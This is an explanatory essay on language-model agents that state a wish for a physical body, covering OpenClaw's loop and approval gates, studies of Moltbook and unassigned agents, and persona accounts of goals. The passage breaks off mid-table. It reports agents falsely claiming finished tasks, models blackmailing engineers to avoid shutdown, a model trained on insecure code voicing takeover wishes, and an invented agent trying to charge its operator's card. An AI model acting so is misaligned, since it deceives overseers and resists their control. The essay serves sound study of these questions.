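# Language model agents that adopt a goal, research it online and try to act on it

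## How an agent runs, and the steps from a stated wish to an act

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop with a second program. The model writes an action, such as a web search or an email, and the program carries it out and returns the result so that the model can write the next one. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, grants its access and is responsible for it. Most agents work on jobs that somebody gave them. Some, running with web access and little supervision, have written that they want something for themselves, such as a physical body, and have then researched the subject and occasionally acted on the wish.

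Several steps separate an agent writing "I want a body" from a robot arm arriving at somebody's door, and the agent can stop at any of them. To tell how far it got, a reader needs to know how the agent's loop works and what records it leaves.

The words "wants" and "goal" describe behaviour here. An agent wants a body if it writes that it does or if it repeatedly acts to get one. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents, uses "believed" and "refused" in the same way, to describe only what an agent observably did and what it reported about itself. Whether the model has experiences is a separate, open question.

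### The loop

OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger, is a good example because many people run it and researchers have studied agents built on it. The program is separate from the model and gives it "hands", as Scientific American's *OpenClaw* puts it. The user picks an existing model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, installs OpenClaw on a computer that stays on, and talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app.

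Suppose the user asks what the cheapest robot arm kit costs. The program first assembles the text that the model will see and sends it to the company that hosts the model. The model then produces either a plain reply or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its settings. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the program intercepts this request and executes it, in this case by running a web search. The program adds the results to the text and calls the model again, and the model may write another tool call or an answer. When the model stops asking for tools, the program delivers the reply and saves the exchange. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same sequence and gives a default time limit of 48 hours for one run, so a single message can set off a lot of work.

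The model can act only through the program, where an operator can log or stop any search, purchase or file deletion. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a check on shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) on a real machine. A command runs only if the operator's policy and a list of allowed commands both permit it and, optionally, the user approves it when asked. Operators can also turn the check off. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on isolated machines with unrestricted shell access and no limits on tools to see what would go wrong.

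### What the model sees when it wakes

The context is all the text the model can see when it writes its next words. OpenClaw's *Context* describes it as "everything OpenClaw sends to the model for a run". It includes the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier tool calls and a few text files from the agent's folder. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. Because space is limited, OpenClaw by default cuts each of the text files at 12,000 characters and all of them together at 60,000.

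One of the files is the persona file, SOUL.md, which sets out who the agent is and what it values. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It asks the agent to have opinions and to prefer things, and it ends by declaring the file the agent's own to revise. A new agent also gets a first-run script. In OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* this starts with "You just woke up. Time to figure out who you are", and among the points for agent and user to settle is what kind of creature the agent is. Neither passage mentions a body. But they do ask the model to write as somebody with preferences, and it would be odd if no preferences turned up. (Why models produce wishes of this particular sort is a matter for the next section.)

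Memory files carry text from one session to another. The agent writes daily notes and a longer-lived file, MEMORY.md. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". Before the program condenses a long conversation to free up space, it runs a silent turn reminding the agent to save what matters. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. A wish or a rule can therefore outlast the conversation that produced it. However, a saved rule such as "Ask before buying anything" is only text for the model to read, and it cannot block a command the way the approval gate does.

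OpenClaw also has scheduled wake-ups, which its developers call heartbeats. Every 30 minutes by default, the program sends the model a fixed message with no person involved. In the earlier version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, this message directed the agent to a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, which research from early 2026 refers to. The current version replaces the file with a short stored note called monitor scratch. The default message gives the agent narrow instructions: follow the note if there is one, do not pick up old tasks from earlier chats, and stay silent if nothing needs attention. However, the agent can rewrite the note for its own future wake-ups. If no note exists, the wake-up still happens and the model decides what to do.

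An agent could pursue a goal for weeks, as Shapira and colleagues describe, by writing the intermediate steps into its checklist, doing one at each wake-up, and adding new ones as obstacles appear. Their agents did this very rarely if at all, and mostly asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Wake-ups often failed to fire during the study, which explains part of this. But after the researchers fixed their set-up, they still did not see agents work this way without explicit instructions from the human operators.

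### Where the goal came from

An assigned goal is one that the operator or user explicitly gave the agent. If a robotics firm instructs its agent to specify and order a body for itself, and the agent says "I want a body," it is restating that instruction, and the explanation for the goal has to come from the firm.

A suggested goal is one that the agent states as its own after a prompt, persona file or conversation pointed towards it. If an operator writes "you long to touch the world" into SOUL.md, the agent will quite likely write that it wants a body. Its statement then shows that the model takes up hints. Running the agent again without that line would test this. The hint can also come from text that arrives through a tool, such as another agent's post about robots.

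A self-generated goal is one that the agent states as its own and that nothing in its instructions or conversation named. "I want a body" is evidence about the model itself only when the goal is self-generated, and one would then expect other agents on the same model to write similar things. This label is by far the hardest to justify, because the grader has to show that nothing in the context named the goal. A single overlooked line in a file can disprove that, so the grader needs the full context, not just the chat window or a screenshot of the agent's message. OpenClaw's chat history hides the heartbeat prompts, so a message produced by a stored instruction can look unprompted. The default persona file complicates even clear cases, because it invites the agent to have preferences without naming any. If an agent with that file writes that it wants a body, the goal still counts as self-generated,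 but the write-up should mention the invitation.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how often a person is behind what looks like an agent's own idea. The study looked at Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and quickly became famous for posts in which agents claimed consciousness and founded a religion. An agent posting on its own heartbeat schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents at irregular times. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each agent's posts by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classes as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

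The 54.8% may well be too high. If an agent that posts every four hours misses two wake-ups in a row, its intervals might be 4, 4, 12, 4 and 4 hours, which would raise its score from zero to about 0.6 without any human involvement. Shapira and colleagues found that missed wake-ups were common on the OpenClaw versions of that time. Still, the score does seem to be related to human involvement. After a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, people had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

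The bigger difficulty is that regular timing can show that nobody was at the keyboard, but not that the agent generated its own goal. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, agents post there because an installed instruction puts the site on their heartbeat checklist. Every 30 minutes, the agent then fetches another list of instructions from Moltbook's server and works through it: "Whatever is in the executable heartbeat loop gets done." Posting is thus an assigned goal even for the agents that Li classes as autonomous, and what they post about may echo whatever they have just read.

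Accounts by an agent's admirers need the same care. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a Northeastern University group, ends its story of how the lab's agents got email with "Nobody told them how. They figured it out." Shapira and colleagues, writing about agents with the same names, report that the researchers encouraged them to open email accounts and that the process took significant human help. They also report that an agent on occasion set up an email service by itself, comparing providers and working through fixes for hours. The researchers therefore supplied the goal, though an agent sometimes worked out the method itself.

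### Five stages of action

Where a goal came from and how far the agent took it are separate matters. The second has five grades.

| Stage | What the agent has done | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Written that it wants something | The output text |
| Planned | Written down steps towards it | The plan itself, in a reply, a note or an unsent draft |
| Researched | Looked for information that would help | The log of search queries and pages opened |
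| Attempted | Issued a tool call meant to change something beyond its own notes and drafts | The executed tool call and the result that came back |
| Took effect | Changed something outside itself | Confirmation from outside the agent, such as a seller's order record or the recipient of an email |

Saving a plan to a file and searching the web both take tool calls, but neither counts as an attempt, because the file is the agent's own and a search only reads information. A tool call that an approval gate stops does count as attempted, with the block noted. Otherwise the grade would depend on the operator's settings, and two agents that behaved identically would be placed at different stages.

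The last row requires outside confirmation because agents misreport what they have done. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues document, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. One agent, in a dispute over a confidential email, had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its whole email client without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Without other evidence, a message such as "I have ordered the kit" proves only that the agent made that statement.

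OpenClaw's own records cover the middle stages fairly well. The program saves a transcript of each session and, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, stores it outside the folder where the agent keeps its notes. It also keeps an audit ledger, but this records only which tool ran and how the run ended. An operator with only the ledger could tell that an agent searched the web eleven times, but not what it searched for or found.

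### An invented trace

The agent, the operator and the events in this example are made up.

An operator runs an agent on OpenClaw with the default persona file, to which she has added one line: "You are curious about what it would be like to touch things." Her heartbeat note reads: "If nothing is urgent, spend some time on your own projects." She has never mentioned robots or bodies to the agent.

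At 19:00 the agent starts on schedule, finds nothing urgent and writes: "I want a body. I read about objects all day and have never picked one up." This wish is *stated*, and the goal is suggested, because the added line about touch points directly to wanting a body.

In the same run, the agent adds to its daily notes: "Body project: compare kits, write to a maker, buy a starter arm." This counts as *planned*. The program makes a tool call to save the note, but nothing changes outside the agent's own files.

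It then runs four searches for robot arm kits and opens two product pages. The queries are in the transcript, so this is *researched*.

The agent wakes again at 19:30. With the earlier run still in its context, it writes an email asking a kit maker to donate a used arm. It saves the email as a draft instead of sending it, perhaps because the default persona file contains an instruction to check before outbound actions nobody asked for. An unsent draft is still graded *planned*, even though it comes after the research. If the program had sent the email, the grade would be *attempted*, and a reply from the maker would show that it took effect.

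A few minutes later the agent writes a shell command that would order a $240 kit on the operator's stored card. The gate holds the command for her approval. She refuses, so the order counts as *attempted, blocked*.

At 20:00 the agent writes in its notes, "Ordered the arm today, should arrive next week." The shop has no such order, and the card shows no charge. The agent has only written another statement, this one false, and may take it as fact when it reads its notes tomorrow.

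Overall, this case counts as a suggested goal that the agent attempted but was blocked from achieving. If the operator had not added her line about touch, and nothing else in the context had mentioned a body, the case would count as a self-generated goal that reached the same stage.

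## How a goal appears in generated text

The operator in that example added a line about touch, and her agent wrote, without being told to, that it wanted a body. A line like that makes some continuations of the text more likely than others, which is the only way anything in the context can affect what a model writes.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model learned to assign these probabilities in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting the next token across a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet.

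People who want things wrote most of the text a language model is trained to predict. A model that didn't account for their wishes would predict that text badly, even though wishes aren't an explicit part of the training procedure. For example, the next line of a homesick sailor's letter is easier to predict if the model has detected that the writer is homesick.

### Continuing in a character's voice

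The pseudonymous writer janus popularised this idea in the essay "Simulators", published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Until then, writers on AI risk had mostly argued about three designs: an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders and an oracle that answers questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus claims that models like GPT are simulators rather than any of these. A simulator can generate text for any number of characters, and on this view any goals in the text belong to the characters.

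Shanahan and colleagues described this idea as role play. A simple chatbot starts with a hidden passage that introduces a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The model then continues the script in the assistant's voice. User messages add to the description of that character and can eventually replace it, so a user can shift the model into a very different role without meaning to.

A conversation narrows the range of characters the model could be playing, without necessarily getting down to one. The model does not choose its part at the start, as an actor would. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player has it generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well,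 because it never had one object in mind and its answers only narrowed the range. Similarly, an agent that writes "I want a body" once might, from exactly the same context, have written that it is content as it is.

The training text may explain why the wish is for a body. Shanahan and colleagues point out that most speakers who say "I" in that text are human, with "vulnerable bodies and finite lives". A model will easily continue in the voice of somebody who fears death. They expect that a model will not play a character with a body if it is told it is an AI and its training text covers what this means. That leaves a character who talks like a person but knows that it has no body. Fiction has many artificial beings in that position who want to become human, such as Pinocchio.

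Shanahan and colleagues write that role play can still have real consequences if the program can send emails or access a bank account. Later tests partly support this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

### How four messages can change the speaker

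A formula makes the account more exact:

P(next | context) = sum over characters c of P(c | context) × P(next | c, context)

P(c | context) is the probability, given the text so far, that character c is speaking. P(next | c, context) is the probability that this character would write the next words. The model's prediction is the average of the second probability over all characters, weighted by the first. The formula describes the model's behaviour and does not require the network to contain a list of characters.

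Suppose that at the start of a chat there is a 2% chance that the speaker is a character who longs for a body. The user then sends four leading messages, such as "Don't you ever wonder what rain feels like?" Each is three times as likely to appear in a story with that character as in one without. By Bayes' rule, each message triples the odds that the speaker is that character.

| Leading messages so far | Odds of the longing character | Probability |
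|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 49 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 9 to 49 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 27 to 49 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 81 to 49 | 62.3% |

If the longing character writes "I want a body" in half of its replies and no other character ever does, the chance that the next reply contains that sentence has risen from 1% to 31%. The user never told the model to want anything and may honestly report that the agent came up with the wish.

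These numbers are invented, and real messages overlap. A fourth message that repeats the third adds little information, so it should not triple the odds again. A message can also lower the probability. If the user next asks for help with a spreadsheet, and that request is three times more likely in a story without the longing character, the probability drops back to 35.5%.

### What happens when the model reads only its own text

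Suppose that nobody writes to the agent any more and it continues alone. If its model is calibrated, which here means that it follows the formula exactly and samples from its own probabilities, the agent does not, on average, talk itself into the wish by writing something wistful, reading it back and becoming more wistful.

Suppose the longing character currently has a probability of 20% in each of 100 runs of an agent, and that it mentions touch in 30% of its next messages while the other characters do so in 10% of theirs. About 14 runs will contain a mention of touch, 6 from the longing character and 8 from the others. In these 14 runs, the probability of the longing character rises to 6 in 14, or 43%. In the other 86, it falls to 14 in 86, or 16%. The average over all 100 runs is still 20%.

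This holds for any set of characters and any possible next words. The average of the updated probabilities is the sum over next words of P(next | context) × P(c | context, next). Each term is the probability, given the context, that c is speaking and those words come next, so the sum is P(c | context), the probability before the update.

Individual runs do change a lot. As the text grows, it usually becomes clear who is speaking, and the probability of the longing character moves towards zero or one. Of the 100 runs, about 20 end with the longing character and about 80 without it. Anyone who saw only the 20 would think that the agents had argued themselves into wanting a body. Screenshots can mislead people in this way, since people rarely post the other 80. Even if the probability is only 2%, an operator who runs fifty such agents should expect about one to end up with the longing character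 without any push.

If many more agents than that adopt the goal of having a body, something must be causing it. Prompts and user replies are obvious candidates, because the model did not sample them from its own probabilities. A user who responds enthusiastically to every wistful remark about having a body and ignores the rest gives the model evidence only in favor of that goal. Search results also come from outside the model, and an agent that looks up robot arms will get back a lot of text about them.

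Sampling settings can also affect whether a wish appears, because operators can often make the software favour likely tokens more strongly than the model's probabilities do. In the example above, software that always took the more likely continuation would never mention touch, so the probability of the longing character would fall from 20% to 16%, then to 13%, and so on. In a context where wistful text was already the most likely, the same setting would make the wish more likely to appear. The last candidate is training, which determines the model's probabilities.

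Real models follow the formula only roughly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave several models the results of 50 coin flips and had them generate more. If a model follows the formula, the expected share of heads should not change as it generates more flips. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian calculation, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, they drifted more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but one model clearly deviated even on the shorter runs.

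Falck and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning is not Bayesian. They also explain why long runs are harder. If a model has a small chance p of going wrong at each step, its chance of having gone wrong somewhere in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1% and m at 100, that is 63%. The models are now old, and the order of a conversation matters, unlike the order of coin flips. Still, the result suggests that an agent left alone for days could drift through accumulated errors, though it gives no reason to think the drift would be towards wanting a body.

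### Claude 3 Opus and the question about a body

A prompt can supply the thing a model writes about wanting. In March 2024, for example, the week Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, a user named Dave Valdman asked the model, "Do you want a body?" *Does Claude Want a Body?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduces the answer. The model called the question fascinating and wrote that it was difficult to know whether it could truly want a body as a human or animal does. It added that physical existence "could potentially expand my capabilities" and open up new ways of learning and interacting.

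The question had already set bodies as the topic, so the model only had to lean towards yes or no and give reasons. It leaned cautiously towards yes. This is at most a suggested goal, and it only just counts as stated, because the model wrote that a body might be useful but that it doubted it could want one.

Daily Nous also reports what the same model wrote for Mikhail Samin, who works on AI alignment and governance, after he told it that nobody was looking. It wrote a story about an AI assistant that wants freedom from constant monitoring. The passages that the post quotes contain fears, hopes and a longing for "growth and connection", but no wish for a body. Both answers follow their prompts closely. If the model had been holding back a strong wish for a body, this supposedly unobserved conversation would have been a good place to mention it.

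Two replies are weak evidence, however. One reader commented on the post that these systems can give radically different answers to the same question, so a single output should not be taken at face value without comparisons. One could ask the question fifty times, and also ask whether the model wants other things, such as a garden or a holiday. If it says that a garden could open up new avenues of learning too, its answer about bodies mostly reflects a habit of agreeing politely.

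### The assistant as one character among many

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that had only been pre-trained, and they left open how far role play describes the products people use. Those products also go through post-training, in which developers adjust the model to give the kinds of answers they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, extends the account to this stage. In pre-training, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and most of what a user sees is this character's behaviour. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not claim the idea is original, and they name janus and Shanahan among its earlier authors.

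Marks and colleagues draw some of their best evidence from a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to the sort of character that would write each answer. Someone who adds security holes to a program without being asked may well be malicious, while someone who adds them on request is only being helpful. A model can therefore acquire a stated goal from training examples that never mention it, which makes the origin of a self-generated goal harder to trace.

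In some documented cases, an AI assistant has described itself as having a body. One Claude model, put in charge of a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Developers wouldn't want an assistant to write this, but a human shopkeeper naturally might, and the model learned from a great deal of human text.

In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a goal it should keep secret. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this particular goal. The model had to complete a sentence about an AI's secret goal, and it used the best-known one. Inviting a model to have personal wishes could similarly produce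 a stock answer, such as wanting a body.

### Conversations that move a model away from the assistant

If the Assistant is one character among many, a conversation should be able to move the model away from it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this movement inside three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes while generating text. The difference between the average activations for those roles and the average for the model's ordinary behaviour gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. They could then measure how close any reply was to the usual assistant along this axis.

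To check that the direction affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it while the models were writing. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When pushed away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Models pushed this way took on other identities more often, and Qwen was the most likely of the three to invent a human life. At least in Qwen, claims to have a body and a past become more common as the model moves away from its usual character.

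Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The same pattern appeared with each of the three models that played the user.

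A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message. Across 15,000 user messages, the content of a message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures moved them away, as did demands that they describe inner experience, such as "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

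This only partly fits the four-message example. Leading messages do influence a model, as the formula predicts, but in the formula evidence accumulates across messages, whereas these models responded mostly to the user's latest message. The effects of the latest message and the earlier conversation are hard to fully separate, because each message depends on what came before it. An operator may therefore be able to return an agent to its task with an ordinary technical request. But an agent whose scheduled prompt keeps asking about its inner life will be influenced in the same direction every time it wakes up.

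The users in these conversations were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time. The axis measures only how far a model is from the usual assistant, not which persona it has taken on. A model far along the axis could be writing as a ghost, a Brazilian economist or an AI that wants hands, and readers can tell which only from the text.

### Text about AI in the training data

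Training sets a model's initial behavior, and conversations then change it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The large amount of existing text about dangerous or lonely AIs might similarly affect how real ones behave.

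In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most material about AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as stories, news articles and research papers, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

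The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The misaligned option would always help with many different bad aims, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Some questions covered situations that also appeared in the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks the researchers had held back.

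| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most here because it concerns text that people wrote. Including that text raised the share of misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Adding more stories about bad AIs had no effect on the textbook questions and a much weaker effect on the other set. Stories about good AIs had a very large effect on both sets.

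The benefit of training on aligned-AI documents also persisted after post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra misaligned-AI documents now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training. These results don't fit well with the simple view that more fiction about rogue AIs leads to more rogue AIs.

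The models tested chose between two written options, could not use tools or carry out long tasks, and were not asked about bodies. Still, if text about AI can change whether a model chooses to avoid shutdown, it quite plausibly also affects the starting probability of a character who wants a body. The worked example assumed 2% for that probability, and these results are not enough to work out the true figure.

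### Preferences that training may have added

All of the accounts so far attribute a wish to a character. The rival view is that training gives the model itself stable preferences, which show up whichever character is speaking. In the extreme version, called the shoggoth after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could in principle take it off.

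A test by Marks and colleagues gives the rival view some support. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that said a coin flip would decide its task. If the coin landed heads, the model would work out a dice probability, one of the tasks it most prefers, and if tails, it would write a script to poison a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with the two sides of the coin swapped, it still favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The same model before post-training typically gave each side about 50%.

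The outcome of a coin flip should not depend on what the Assistant prefers, and the model was completing the user's words, so the result counts against the idea that a trained model only predicts what text would naturally come next. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, as in the shoggoth view. It may have learned to continue stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, including other speakers' lines, in which case the preferences still belong to the character.

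The researchers note, as evidence against the "shoggoth" view that a model has a hidden agenda behind the character it plays, that trained models usually show no sign of one outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the markers that set up a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. The researchers also expect that much heavier post-training could produce goals that belong to no character, although they did not find that their account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

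Running an agent again without the hints would help an operator choose between the two views. A character's wish for a body should mostly disappear, while one that training put into the model should persist. The coin-flip result is strong, but it concerns a preference that developers deliberately create in post-training, when they train models to refuse to help with mass poisoning. They have no comparable reason to train a model to want a body. Researchers could easily run a version of the test in which heads wins the agent a robot arm and tails wins it nothing. A strong bias towards heads that was absent before post-training would be much better evidence that training put the wish into the model than any number of agents writing that they want a body.

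## What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Several researchers and hobbyists have given agents free time and tools but no assignment, and the agents mostly wrote software, essays and records of their own activity. If training had given models a strong wish for a body, it should show up under these conditions. In the most careful study, no agent in 18 runs asked for a new capability. In the AI Village, a public project, none of 30 choices that agents made in their free weeks concerned a body. The closest case to a wish for a body is an anonymous log in which an agent lists a camera among the things it wants.

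### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran an agent three times on each of six models. The agent program runs in cycles. In each one, the model can reason, use its tools and write a final response, which the program gives back to it as a private note at the start of the next cycle. A run could continue indefinitely, but Szeider stopped each one after ten cycles.

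The agents had a database where they could save, search and delete notes that lasted from cycle to cycle. They could also message the human operator, who replied briefly and never wrote first. They could not browse the web or run code.

At the start of every cycle, the agent received a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", required it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" The agent could therefore explore whatever it liked, but doing nothing for ten cycles would have gone against its instructions.

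Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent, for example, studied ant colony optimisation, a method in which simulated ants find good routes by leaving pheromone for others to follow. It proposed a negative pheromone to mark bad routes, worked out the equations for a case with two routes and wrote a Python program to test the idea. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced the code in its reasoning and found four bugs. It didn't ask the operator for a tool that runs code, though this was an obvious time to do so.

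A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability, but it read its notes instead. It attributed this to "a strong internal pull" to return to its identity before acting. A simpler explanation is that an agent with a database of notes tends to start by reading them.

One of the Opus agents began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. It went on to Gödel's theorems, theories of consciousness and chaos theory, and finally concluded that its time was finite and therefore precious.

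The operator's replies had some influence on these topics. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then chose emergence as its first subject. The Opus agent reached its conclusion about finite time after the operator remarked that their exchange was "not an infinite game since I'm mortal". Both look more like suggested goals than self-generated ones, even though the operator was trying not to interfere.

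Szeider reports that no agent asked for expanded capabilities, including a body, money or more computing power. None complained about its tools or tried to persist beyond the end of its session. The Opus agent wrote that "wasted cycles can't be recovered" but did not try to get more cycles. Szeider suggests that current models may treat the limits of their situation as given and explore within them.

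The result is real, but the setup limits what it shows. An agent could only ask for something by messaging the operator, and some models rarely did. The o3 agents averaged 0.7 messages per run, against 8.3 for Sonnet. The agents also had no web access, so they couldn't look up robots or come across anyone else's. Eighteen runs could also miss a wish that appears in one run out of ten.

The differences between models are easier to believe. All six runs on the two OpenAI models became projects, and all three on Opus became philosophy. The prompt was the same for every model, so training probably accounts for most of the difference. However, Szeider set the models to favour their most likely tokens strongly, which makes repeated runs of one model resemble each other. Three similar runs at these settings are weaker evidence of a stable habit than three at ordinary settings would be. (Grok had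 one of the strictest settings and still went three different ways.)

After the tenth cycle, Szeider also had each of the six models take over each of the 18 histories, as if it had written them, and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a mature human's). With their own histories, GPT-5, o3 and Grok averaged 1.0, Opus 5.3, and Gemini and Sonnet 8.3. But Grok averaged 9.3 when it took over Sonnet's histories. The same model can report no experience or nearly human experience depending on the history it is given, and a stated wish for a body could easily vary in the same way.

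### An agent that had to invent its own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent that writes a task for itself before it acts. The agent uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and can run code and list, read and write files. It first reads any message from the user. If the user has set a task, the agent may refine or replace it, and if not, its instructions are to propose one. It then solves the task by planning, writing code and reading the output, and saves a summary to a file that it can consult in later runs.

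When it received no user messages for several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square and perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the training data. Like Claude Opus 4 with its paperclips, the model gave a stock answer, in this case beginner programming exercises.

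The agent solved its tasks well but was poor at choosing them. It sometimes repeated a task in the next run because it hadn't recorded finishing it, or had recorded the answer without the question. Saving the task, the action and the outcome together produced the most varied tasks. The agent explored the files around it only if the system prompt encouraged this, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task but didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

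The agent also failed at questions phrased as being about itself, seemingly because it didn't connect the program in the folder with the one it was running in. When asked which prompt template "the agent" used, it searched the folder, found the program and answered correctly. This suggests that it had little tendency to make itself the subject, whereas Szeider's agents did so in 11 of their 18 runs. It doesn't explain why the agent never wished for a body, since a model can write "I want a body" without recognising its own source code.

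Nachkov and colleagues describe the agent's behavior without giving counts, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about current ones. Their most useful finding for an operator is that the agent explored only when the system prompt included a particular sentence that made it curious.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village lasts much longer than either experiment, and its agents can use the web. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it on weekdays since April 2025. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith explains that each agent has its own Linux computer, an email account and a place in a shared group chat. Each agent's prompt contains its memory, the latest events and some facts about its situation. After every 40 actions, the program prompts the agent to write down what to keep and then starts a fresh session. The agents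 keep their memories even when they get a new goal.

AI Digest usually sets the agents' goal but regularly lets them choose their own for a week. Staff send an opening message and typically one to four more before the week ends. Viewers could also write in the group chat until AI Digest ended this in August 2025. They helped the agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The four earliest free periods, which AI Digest called holidays, took place while viewers could still write in the chat, so it is hard to know whose ideas the agents were following. AI Digest reports that during these holidays, agents wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction epic together and o3 ran a cyberpunk role-playing game.

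The table gives the first main project that the Village's published summaries report for each agent in four later free weeks. The August week may still overlap with the period of open chat.

| Week | What the agents chose |
|---|---|
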